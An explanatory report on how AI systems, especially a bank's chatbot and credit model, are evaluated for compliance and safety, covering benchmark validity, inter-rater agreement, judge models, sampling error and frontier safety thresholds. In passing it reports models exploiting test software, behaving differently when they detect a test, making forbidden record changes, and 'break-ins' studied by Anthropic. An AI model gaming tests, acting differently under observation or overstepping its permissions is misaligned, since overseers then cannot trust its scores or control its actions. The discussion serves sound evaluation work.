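A valid measure of how a model answers isolated questions may still be a poor guide to how a product behaves. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68 per cent use isolated single-turn tests, in which the model answers one message with no follow-up. Borrowers rarely use a bank's chatbot that way. A borrower might ask about missing a payment, explain over several messages that money is tight, and finally ask the chatbot to agree that one missed payment will do no harm. The chatbot may give the correct warning at the start but drop it by the end, and a single-turn test would not detect the change.

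Yu and colleagues also found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm. A chatbot that passes 98 per cent of its tests could have failed the rest by being rude to customers or by falsely telling them that they had been approved for a loan.

Pass rates also leave out how often a situation arises. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 per cent of requests related to self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful requests. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests were gave about 11 self-harm failures and 69 hate failures per million requests. Users would therefore see about six times as many failures on hateful requests, even though the two refusal rates look similar.

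The software around a model can change its score too. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions from BBQ and another safety benchmark to GPT-5.3 Instant, both through the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface that evaluators normally use. With web search off, the website's answers were slightly less accurate on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. When the researchers repeated questions under identical conditions, the model answered up to 21 per cent of them inconsistently. The study covers only one company's model, but it gives a bank good reason to test its own chatbot, with its own instructions and data in place, instead of relying on the developer's score.

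### Developers and models that respond to the test

A score can also lose its validity once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a rubric gives marks for warning borrowers about risk. A chatbot trained to maximise the score may attach the same warning to every reply, even one about branch opening hours. Its score would rise, but customers would learn to ignore the warning.

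Developers can also train a model on the test items, deliberately or by accident, so that it remembers the answers. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes two cases that damaged trust in benchmarks. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and later used it to advertise a model, having promised only verbally not to train on the questions. These cases don't show that OpenAI trained on the questions or that companies routinely cheat. Both concern tests of ability, but a compliance test that decides whether a product can be sold would give developers at least as strong a motive to inflate their scores.

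Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some test items secret and replacing them regularly. If a chatbot refuses 98 per cent of the published requests for help with fraud but only 80 per cent of new ones of similar difficulty, the bank should trust the lower figure.

Models can undermine a test without help from their developers. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a METR report on models that exploited the test software or visible test cases instead of doing the task. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers look for this by comparing how a model behaves when it appears to be monitored and when it does not. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that these findings depend on the prompts and scoring methods used, so the findings do not give a general rate at which models adapt to tests.

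A model that notices it is being tested can score higher or lower as a result. A chatbot that suspects a test might refuse more requests than usual and look safer than it is. A model that recognises a simulation might take harm less seriously and look more dangerous than it is. This may have happened in Anthropic's simulations of its models' break-ins. An evaluator who finds that a model has noticed the test therefore can't just adjust the score up or down, and needs to examine conversations from ordinary use.

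### How much evidence a claim needs

Despite these problems, some scores are still useful, because some claims need little evidence. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers based on that paper, turns this into three questions: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match? The bank's 188 refusals out of 200 could support claims of very different strength.

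| Claim about the bank's chatbot | What the claim requires |
|---|---|
| It refused 188 of these 200 requests | An accurate judge |
| It refuses about 94 per cent of such requests | A random sample of them; with 200, the true rate could plausibly be 90 to 97 per cent |
| Customers rarely get help with fraud from it | Longer conversations with the bank's own system, repeated after updates |
| It is harmless | Tests for the other harms, and a defensible way to weigh them |
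| It complies with the law | An interpretation of each legal duty, and evidence that the chatbot meets it |

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* describes a 2016 study in which Gulshan and colleagues tested a program that detects an eye disease caused by diabetes. The program's readings of photographs closely matched those of ophthalmologists. This is solid evidence for the narrow claim that the program can find the disease in such photographs. Showing that it improves care in a busy clinic would require a trial there.

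Legal duties vary in the same way. The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine describes a specific behaviour, so an evaluator can ask a chatbot in many ways whether it is a machine and count the honest answers. A duty to treat customers fairly is closer to privacy or hate, where benchmarks with the same label ranked models differently. This comparison is only an inference, because the HarmBench audit, the crossed experiment and the 56-benchmark study compared test results with each other. None checked whether the models with better scores were the ones that regulators or courts later found to have obeyed the law.

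## Do assessors agree with each other?

Evaluators seldom have a later court ruling to check a compliance score against, but they can check reliability by giving several assessors the same evidence and comparing their verdicts. If one auditor passes a bank's credit system and another fails it, the bank's result depends partly on whom it hired. In recent studies, people judging compliance often agreed only moderately. Judge models can be far more consistent, but some consistently make the same mistakes.

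### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two auditors judge the same 100 credit systems. They agree that 70 are compliant and 10 are not, so their agreement rate is 80 per cent. They disagree on the other 20, and each auditor is the stricter one on 10 of those.

They would have agreed on many of these without opening a file. Each auditor says "compliant" 80 times. If they handed out those verdicts at random, both would say "compliant" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of systems and "non-compliant" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, which makes 68 per cent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the auditors got beyond that:

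κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The same 80 per cent can go with very different kappas:

| | Both "compliant" | Both "non-compliant" | Split evenly | Agreement | By chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly compliant | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
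| Evenly mixed | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| No shared failures | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

The two auditors in the last row agree 80 per cent of the time, but whenever one finds a failure, the other does not. They would be little help to a regulator looking for unlawful systems.

Kappa can also understate how well assessors agree. When nearly every case is compliant, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Ahmed and colleagues asked human annotators whether 60 model replies complied with statements in OpenAI's Model Spec. Most replies did, so the kappas were low, and the researchers compared them with one another rather than interpreting their absolute values. On average, each annotator agreed with the judge models at least as well as with the other annotators. Evaluators can avoid much of this confusion by publishing the counts along with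 kappa.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on three benchmarks and found that correcting for chance lowered every model's agreement score by 33 to 41 percentage points. With a reduction of that size, a judge model with 80 per cent raw agreement would have a corrected score of only about 0.39 to 0.47.

### Ordered grades and several assessors

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That suits a yes-or-no verdict, but on a scale from 0 to 3 a disagreement between 2 and 3 is less serious than one between 0 and 3. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty and compares the average penalty with what chance would produce:

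weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of levels between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two assessors score 15 security controls in each of two software projects. Both used the same rubric and looked only at a fixed list of files. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60 per cent). Eleven of the 12 disagreements were by one level and the other was by two. Neither assessor was consistently stricter.

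| | Average penalty | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Linear weights | 0.43 | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.50 | 1.84 | 0.73 |

The assessors disagreed more often than a kappa of 0.73 alone might suggest. Whether a one-level difference matters depends on what the score is for. If a control needed at least a 2 to pass, the assessors would have reached opposite verdicts on 5 of the 30.

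Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic, dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracting the result from 1. It works for any number of assessors and doesn't require all of them to judge every case. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, explains that by convention an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good.

### Legal experts and the AI Act

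The most direct evidence on agreement about AI law comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act by comparing their judgements with those of humans. Companies publish hardly any of the technical documentation that the Act requires, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems for eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring. Each excerpt dealt with a single article of the Act, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and security. The researchers instructed the model to depict compliance in a third of the excerpts and a violation in the rest.

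The annotators were two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student. All six listed regulation among their specialisms and attended a training session on the Act. Most were not specialists in AI law, because few such specialists were willing and able to do so much annotation. Three of the six rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and explained their rating. The instructions allowed about 20 minutes for each excerpt.

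Their alpha was 0.651, just below the usual minimum, which means that ratings of the same excerpt differed about a third as much as chance would predict. Two annotators with opposite leanings caused much of the disagreement. One rated about 0.9 points lower than the others and one 0.6 points higher. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept all the ratings to avoid choosing data after seeing the results, and nobody had shown that the strict annotator was wrong about the law. A bank could expect those two annotators' ratings to differ by about 1.5 points, more than a third of the scale.

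The three annotators disagreed most about a credit-scoring system. They scored its documentation 1, 5 and 5 for compliance with the article on risk management.

An excerpt about a traffic safety system shows how informed readers can differ. The provider had trained the system mostly on data from affluent central districts. Outlying areas had about 35 per cent of the road network but supplied less than 12 per cent of the incident reports, and the system underestimated hazards there. The provider had measured this bias, had not fully removed it, and had warned users. The annotators rated the excerpt 2, 3 and 3. All three noticed the unrepresentative data, but they differed over how much a known and disclosed fault should count. One explained that they had not given a 1 because the article has "few brightline requirements".

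### What matching the median proves

Marino and colleagues then gave the excerpts to ten AI models, all from 2025 or earlier, and compared each model's ratings with the median of the three human ratings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.863. It matched the median exactly on 60 per cent of the excerpts and was within one point on all but 7 of the 120. OpenAI's o3 mini did worst, at 0.624.

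The model's 0.863 and the annotators' 0.651 are different statistics and, more importantly, compare different things, so the higher figure does not show that the model was more reliable than the lawyers. Alpha, the annotators' figure, compares individual people with one another, whereas the models only had to match the median of the annotators' ratings, which filters out individual quirks. If three annotators rate an excerpt 2, 3 and 4, no two of them agree, but a model that answers 3 matches the median perfectly.

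A fairer comparison is to set one annotator aside and check whether the model's ratings or that person's are closer to those of the other two. The researchers did this for 60 excerpts and three annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an adequate substitute for all three people, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two of them, and the other seven models for none. This is reasonable evidence that the best models could replace an annotator in this exercise without making the ratings less consistent.

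Matching the annotators' median is much weaker evidence that models can tell whether a system is lawful. No court had interpreted these articles when the annotators rated the excerpts, so the median is only the middle opinion of three readers. For the credit-scoring excerpt rated 1, 5 and 5, a model that answered 1 would make the largest possible error against the median of 5, even though it would be right if a court later took the strict annotator's view.

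The invented documents also made the task easier. The researchers told GPT-4.1 mini not to create violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation, so the evidence of a fault was normally in the text. By contrast, the invented bank's written policy did not show that its refusal letters gave false reasons. The annotators found most of the excerpts plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, but real assessments also involve interviews and follow-up questions.

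### Judge models with a shared leaning

Summary measures such as kappa can also hide whether a judge model tends to rate too high or too low. In the AIReg-Bench test, o3 mini rated 54.2 per cent of the excerpts above the human median and only 1.7 per cent below it. A bank that used it to check documentation would often get an approval that the experts would not have given. Telling a model to be harsher can make it stricter without making it better at telling good documentation from bad. When Marino and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its average overrating fell from 0.46 to 0.13 points, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722.

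Adding another judge model won't correct a bias that both models share. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini both rated excerpts nearly half a point too high on average. Their kappa with each other was 0.92, but their kappas with the human median were only 0.775 and 0.730, respectively.

Other studies have found large gaps in strictness between assessors. In *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, Zietsman (2026) had three models score 34 files that tell AI coding agents how to behave, with up to 5 points per file for things such as a clear definition of success. The average score was 2.24 from Claude, 2.51 from OpenAI's Codex and 3.68 from Gemini. Zietsman treats files scoring below 2.5 as structurally incomplete, which applied to 50 per cent of them with Claude and 15 per cent with Gemini. All three models still found the same principle weakest, so the relative results were more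 dependable than the verdicts on whether files were complete.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three judge models with three people on legal reasoning about human rights cases. The models agreed with each other more than the people did on how comprehensive the reasoning was (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09). Each model's scores correlated weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33), and the paper concludes that the models shared their own pattern rather than following human judgement. That may be right, but when people agree this little, their average is a poor standard that even an excellent judge could not match closely. The people did agree on how to rank the three setups being tested, which again suggests that assessors can agree on rankings even when they disagree on exact scores.

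### What a repeatable score guarantees

A judge model can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 conversations in which AI agents handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, assessed each conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks whether the customer database ended up in the correct state, only 56.2 per cent of the time. Of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, the judge passed 929.

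In a sample of 120 conversations, two people confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed a record when it should not have, for example by cancelling a booking that the airline's policy did not allow anyone to cancel. The judge passed all 11, even with access to the policy. A simple program caught all of them by checking whether the request called for a change and whether one had occurred. Somebody had to specify beforehand which requests should lead to a change, and the program missed 25 cases in which the agent made an expected change wrongly.

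A stronger judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes when it did not have the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people had judged correct in every respect. A company could therefore get a lenient or a severe judge by choosing whether to include the policy in the prompt.

Repeatability does rule out one source of error, since an unchanged bank won't pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday because the judge's verdict changed. This holds only while the judge stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay markers, warns that providers can alter a model without notice or withdraw it mid-study. It recommends measuring a judge's severity regularly, which it says costs a few hundred dollars. A judge also needs checking on the task it will be used for. In *Reliability without Validity*, models moved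 by as many as 14 places in the ranking of judges between benchmarks, and some very consistent judges strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

A fixed formula has similar limits. Huang and colleagues proved that their formula always gives the same result for the same scores, and that a stronger control never makes an attack look easier. This is useful to anyone who has to defend a rating. But people supply the scores, and the two assessors had disagreed on 12 of 30, so the formula could give different results depending on whose scores it used.

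### Sampling error in a pass rate

Suppose a regulator requires a bank's chatbot to answer at least 90 per cent of questions about loan costs correctly. A tester picks 100 questions at random, and the chatbot gets 92 right. Another 100 questions might give a different figure. For a single pass rate, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.92 × 0.08/100) = 0.027

The usual 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, here from 87 to 97 per cent. The chatbot may therefore fall short of the requirement even though it passed the test. If its true rate were 89 per cent, it would get at least 90 of 100 questions right about 45 per cent of the time. With 1,000 questions, its chance of scoring at least 90 per cent would drop to about 17 per cent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

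Running the same 100 questions again does not solve this. If the chatbot and judge were perfectly repeatable, the result would be 92 every time. That would look precise, but it would not show how the chatbot handles questions the tester did not ask.

The same problem can arise, less obviously, when a test repeats its tasks. Im found forbidden changes in 60 of 540 conversations without added safeguards, or 11.1 per cent. The conversations came from 90 tasks, each run six times, and runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. Allowing for this, Im reports an interval of 6.1 to 16.5 per cent. Treating all 540 as independent would give a narrower interval, from about 8.5 to 13.8 per cent. Likewise, a bank that asks its chatbot 20 questions ten times each has much less evidence than it would get from 200 different questions.

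Even the wider interval applies only to this mix of tasks. The agents made forbidden changes in 19.3 per cent of the airline conversations and 0.8 per cent of the shop conversations, so a test with a larger share of airline tasks would have produced a higher overall rate for the same agents.

### Getting assessors to agree

Training assessors together can help less than the rise in their raw agreement suggests. In Im's study, the two assessors, Im and a colleague from the same company, at first agreed on whether an agent had followed company policy in 65 per cent of conversations. They discussed the criterion, then judged the conversations again separately. Agreement rose to 74 per cent, but kappa stayed at 0.306 because both had started to answer "compliant" more often, which also raised the agreement expected by chance.

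They had also changed what counted as compliance. Under the new criterion, an agent complied if the final result was in line with the policy, even if it had broken a rule along the way and then corrected the mistake. That definition is reasonable for some purposes, but it would be wrong for a bank that must not disclose a customer's data, because a later apology does not undo the disclosure.

Narrower questions and clearer criteria seem to help more. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two judge models had a kappa of 0.90 on whether a model had obeyed a harmful request, but they gave its reply the same harmfulness grade only 63 per cent of the time. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of honest research, two judges with a shared decision rubric reached a kappa of 0.942, though it fell to 0.846 when the requests disguised what the user wanted. This fits the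 crossed scorer study's finding that explicit criteria reduce variation.

Rubrics work best when each grade has an anchor, meaning a description or example of the evidence that earns it. Huang's assessors disagreed mostly when documents described a practice but no file showed that anyone had enforced it. A bank, for instance, might have a policy requiring quarterly bias tests but no record of any results. A rubric could award 1 for the policy alone, 2 for one set of results and 3 for results from every quarter, so assessors would have much less to disagree about.

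If disagreements remain, the assessors can review the evidence together and agree on one score, a process called adjudication. Huang's assessors kept the lower score when the evidence was still ambiguous, so a provider could not earn credit for a control it had not documented. Adjudication can hide how much the assessors disagreed, so Im published both people's original labels and repeated the analysis without the 80 of the 360 labels that they had settled by discussion. The main results held, but the ranking of the evaluators on policy compliance changed, so Im does not claim that any of them is best at judging it.

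Outsiders can make the same kind of check when individual grades are published, but the AI Safety Index keeps them confidential. For professional auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could send the same file to several firms and publish how far their findings differed. The findings could differ even if every firm were independent of the company under audit, because two honest auditors can interpret a duty differently.

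### When disagreement is evidence

Some disagreement is worth keeping because it shows that a norm is unsettled. Zietsman interprets the three models' different averages this way, as evidence that there is not yet a settled way to score the five principles. But Gemini's higher average could also just mean that it scores more leniently, and a constant difference in strictness reflects the assessors more than the standard.

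Disagreement that varies from case to case is more informative than a general difference in strictness. The three judge models that Zhang and colleagues used to check replies against the Model Spec had a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two assessors, of 0.42 across 5,000 replies. Claude 4 Sonnet was the strictest, flagging 48 per cent of the replies as problematic. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36 per cent but disagreed with each other on 23 per cent of the replies, which differing strictness cannot explain.

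One reply helped a parent plan a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The o3 judge accepted the reply because it contained no false statements. Claude found a violation because leaving out two well-established theories made the curriculum less accurate. As in the earlier dispute over a financial disclaimer, OpenAI could settle this disagreement by clarifying the rule.

People who disagree about a law can test whether the law is the cause by first comparing the facts they relied on. If the annotator who gave the credit-scoring documentation a 1 had overlooked a paragraph about risk controls, the disagreement would probably disappear once somebody pointed out the paragraph. If all three annotators had read it and still disagreed about whether the controls were adequate, more training might only teach them to repeat the trainer's opinion.

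A bank that received those ratings should therefore read the strict annotator's reasons before relying on a median of 5. Those reasons might describe a risk that the other annotators missed, or an interpretation that a court could adopt. If assessors repeatedly disagreed over the same phrase, a regulator could issue guidance on it, then have new assessors rate the same files to see whether their ratings were closer.

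## When to use each method and how to combine them

Regulators can reduce disagreement among assessors by clarifying a requirement, but they can't turn every requirement into something a program can check. A bank that wants to know whether its credit system is lawful and fair will usually need both qualitative and quantitative methods, and it has to decide which to rely on for each question.

### Choosing a method for each question

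Counting is normally enough to check compliance with a rule, such as the 30-day limit for answering a consumer's application. To apply a standard, such as "within a reasonable time", an auditor has to weigh the circumstances. Some rules also require an auditor to read files. The 30 days start when an application is complete, so a bank could keep a perfect record by asking for one more document whenever it was running late, and an auditor could detect this only by reading the correspondence.

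Evaluators also need to know what to count. At the bank with the faulty refusal letters, a program could have found every affected letter, but only after an interview had revealed the outdated list of reasons. An auditor is therefore better for a new product or an unfamiliar complaint, and a score is better for a fault that people already understand.

Scores become more attractive as the number of systems grows, because a test takes a long time to design but little time to repeat. Suppose a test of refusal letters takes 1,500 hours to design and check, then 5 hours for each lender, while an audit takes 200 hours for each lender. The test takes less time overall if a regulator has eight or more lenders to examine (1,500 / (200 − 5) ≈ 7.7). For a single lender, the audit takes 200 hours and the test takes 1,505.

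The time and money these methods take are hard to compare because the published figures cover very different work. AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 hours, so repeating it at 400 lenders would occupy about 400 people for a year. Annotators in the AI Act study had about 20 minutes for each excerpt, and checking a judge model's severity costs a few hundred dollars. But a check that takes little time or money to run can depend on extensive preparation, such as the thousands of criteria that experts wrote for MoReBench.

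Automated tests also suit frequent small changes, since a bank can rerun them after every update. A large change calls for an auditor, because the old test may no longer measure the right thing. For example, if the bank starts using applicants' phone records, a test that covers only income and repayment history will keep returning the same good score even if the phone records cause problems.

The choice also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a bank's chatbot reveals no account numbers in 300 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At 50,000 conversations a month, that would mean 500 leaks a month. An auditor who establishes that the chatbot has no access to account numbers gives much stronger assurance than a longer test would. For a minor, reversible mistake, such as a misspelt name in a letter, the test alone is good enough.

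Finally, the choice of method can depend on who may want to contest the result. A woman whom the bank refused needs to know why, and learning that 98 per cent of its letters are accurate does little to help her. A lender facing a fine might prefer a published formula, because it can redo the calculation and point out any error the regulator made. An inspector's general impression of its fairness would be much harder to rebut.

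### Three ways to combine them

An evaluator can begin with interviews and files, then count the kinds of fault they reveal. This avoids building a score around whatever data happen to be available. Anthropic did something similar when it studied break-ins by its models and then searched for more cases. But the count will cover only the kinds of fault that someone noticed at the start.

The reverse order, scoring first and auditing second, suits a regulator with many lenders. Suppose it scores 400 lenders and sends auditors to the 12 with the strangest results. It should also audit a random sample of the other 388, because auditing only the flagged lenders can reveal false alarms but not missed faults. If auditors find serious faults at 3 of 20 randomly chosen lenders, then probably between about 20 and 140 of the unflagged lenders have serious faults, which is more than the 12 that were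 flagged.

The two methods can also run in parallel, preferably with separate teams. The auditor should write down the findings before seeing the score, because a score of 98 per cent makes a doubtful letter look like a rare exception.

Using methods in parallel is especially useful when a model may behave differently under test. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models answered apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect scrutiny. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before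 they happen. An evaluator has good reason to use both, because tests can pose situations that have not yet arisen and samples show how the model treats ordinary users.

Methods used in parallel will sometimes give conflicting results, so the evaluator needs a rule for resolving conflicts before seeing any results. A bank that sets the rule afterwards can choose whichever result it prefers.

### A combined evaluation of the bank's credit system

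Suppose the bank has replaced its letter program and wants to evaluate its car-loan system over six months. In that time, 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the model refuses 3,000 of each.

The auditor starts with interviews and learns that loan officers can overrule the model's refusals. The bank had never compared these overrides by sex, because its final approval rates looked almost equal, at 72.7 per cent for men and 71.5 per cent for women. It now adds the comparison to its plan. It also decides that at least 98 per cent of refusal letters must give a true and principal reason, and that any gap in override rates too large to be chance needs an explanation. (The law does not permit 2 per cent of letters to be false. Below 98 per cent, the bank will redesign the program as well as correct the letters.)

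The bank and the auditor then agree on how to handle a conflict:

1. Check whether both methods covered the same cases and used the same definition.
2. If they disagree about a fact, go back to the original records.
3. If they disagree about a definition, follow the wording of the requirement and repeat the work that used the wrong one.
4. Until the conflict is settled, act on the worse result.

The fourth step will sometimes lead the bank to fix something that works. The bank accepts this because a needless repair takes a few days, whereas an inaccurate letter can leave an applicant trying to correct the wrong problem.

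| Question | Score | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bank answer within 30 days? | Yes for 19,988 of 20,000 applications | The 12 late answers were late |
| Do the letters give a true and principal reason? | Yes for 98.6 per cent of 5,580 letters | 6 of 50 letters give a minor reason |
| Do officers overrule refusals equally often for men and women? | 270 of 3,000 men (9 per cent), 150 of 3,000 women (5 per cent) | All 40 overrides examined had a sound reason |

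The late answers need no further debate, since each of the 12 missed the deadline.

The letters pass the program's scoring but fail the audit. The program and the auditor had access to the same records but defined an acceptable reason differently. The program accepted any reason that had lowered the applicant's score. One letter cited a short credit history, which had lowered the score by 2 points, but omitted recent overdrafts, which had lowered it by 60. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, so the auditor's definition prevails under the third step.

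The bank rewrites the program to look for the largest factors and runs it again on all 5,580 letters. It now finds 502 bad letters instead of 78, and the score drops from 98.6 to 91.0 per cent. The auditor had estimated from a sample that 12 per cent of letters failed, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 per cent, and the new failure rate of 9 per cent falls within that range. Averaging the original score with the audit result would have given about 93 per cent, but that number would have combined two incompatible definitions.

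The auditor found nothing wrong with the overrides, but the count showed a gap of 4 percentage points between men and women. A gap that large would be extremely unlikely in groups of this size if officers treated both sexes alike (z is about 6.1). The first step explains the conflict. The auditor had read only successful overrides and had nothing to compare them with. The auditor now reads the refusals that nobody overruled and finds women whose circumstances were just as good as those in the successful overrides. Officers had reviewed a refusal only when somebody phoned about it, and car dealers phoned more often on behalf of men.

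Every override was reasonable, but men had more chances of getting one. Nobody could have seen this in a single file or learned about the phone calls from the count. The gap may not breach Regulation B, which now covers only intentional discrimination, but it could be unlawful in New York and it breaks the bank's own pledge to treat applicants alike. The bank starts telling every refused applicant how to ask for a review.

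From then on, the bank runs the letter program every month and brings the auditor back if the score falls below 98 per cent or the model changes. Reading all 5,580 letters at 20 minutes each would have taken 1,860 hours, compared with about 17 for the sample of 50.

The rule can't resolve every disagreement. If two lawyers disagreed about whether an applicant's second-largest factor counts as "principal", the bank would follow the stricter reading, report the disagreement and wait for a regulator or court to decide.

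### Combined assessments in practice

*A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that presents technical tests, questionnaires and legal compliance on one dashboard. It covers fairness, explainability, robustness, transparency, bias and sustainability. One questionnaire, for companies, sorts a project's risks into 15 categories and turns answers about their practices into a numerical risk score.

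The team, which included a researcher from the bank ING, tried the tool on credit decisions, using the public German Credit dataset and models that included a decision tree. The EU's AI Act treats such decisions as high-risk, so the case links technical results to legal duties. But a public dataset doesn't cover refusal letters or the work of loan officers, so a bank would have to examine those separately.

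A second case shows why a person has to interpret the scores. Teixeira and colleagues measured how similar different outlets' reports were in a collection of more than 16,000 news articles about the war in Ukraine. They proposed that when most outlets' reports of an event are alike, one that differs sharply may be untrustworthy. Russian and Ukrainian outlets differed greatly on most events, but the measure can't show which side is wrong. An outlet that was alone in reporting the truth would look like the least trustworthy. A low similarity score is therefore a good reason for a person to check the articles, but it isn't enough to conclude that an outlet is untrustworthy.

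Auditing firms have begun to sell combined assessments too. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents. Combining them this way makes sense because an agent's behaviour can change much faster than the way a company supervises it.

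### The dispute over safety thresholds

People disagree most about whether to rely on numbers or judgement when evaluating the most advanced models. Developers of these models publish frameworks that describe when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

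The argument for using numbers is that a company judging its own model loses money if it finds the model too dangerous to release, and vague criteria make it easier to defend releasing it. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a highly capable model once its risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the institute objects that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group.

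Anthropic moved the other way. Its original policy set capability levels in advance and attached stricter safeguards to each. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version in February, it said that these levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models had come close to some of the levels, and it could not tell whether they had passed them.

Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. A fixed score on the quick tests would have been a clear threshold, but it would have measured biological knowledge rather than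 the ability to help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead of passing specified tests. The policy acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge whether the arguments are adequate, but for now its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. About once a year, outsiders will also review whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

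The arguments themselves can be hard to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims that use the weaker ratings "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but not if the same mistake undermines them all. If Anthropic gave rough probabilities, it would at least have to state how it combined the four claims.

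OpenAI also combines tests with judgement. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) said that test results for the Astra model, "in addition to expert assessments", meant that the company could not rule out critical capabilities. This wording is cautious, since OpenAI did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous. But outsiders can't tell from the wording which test result would have changed the conclusion.

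Anthropic's policy contains one numeric threshold, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, and if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows by a factor of 9 each year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a single year.

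METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which includes the threshold of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

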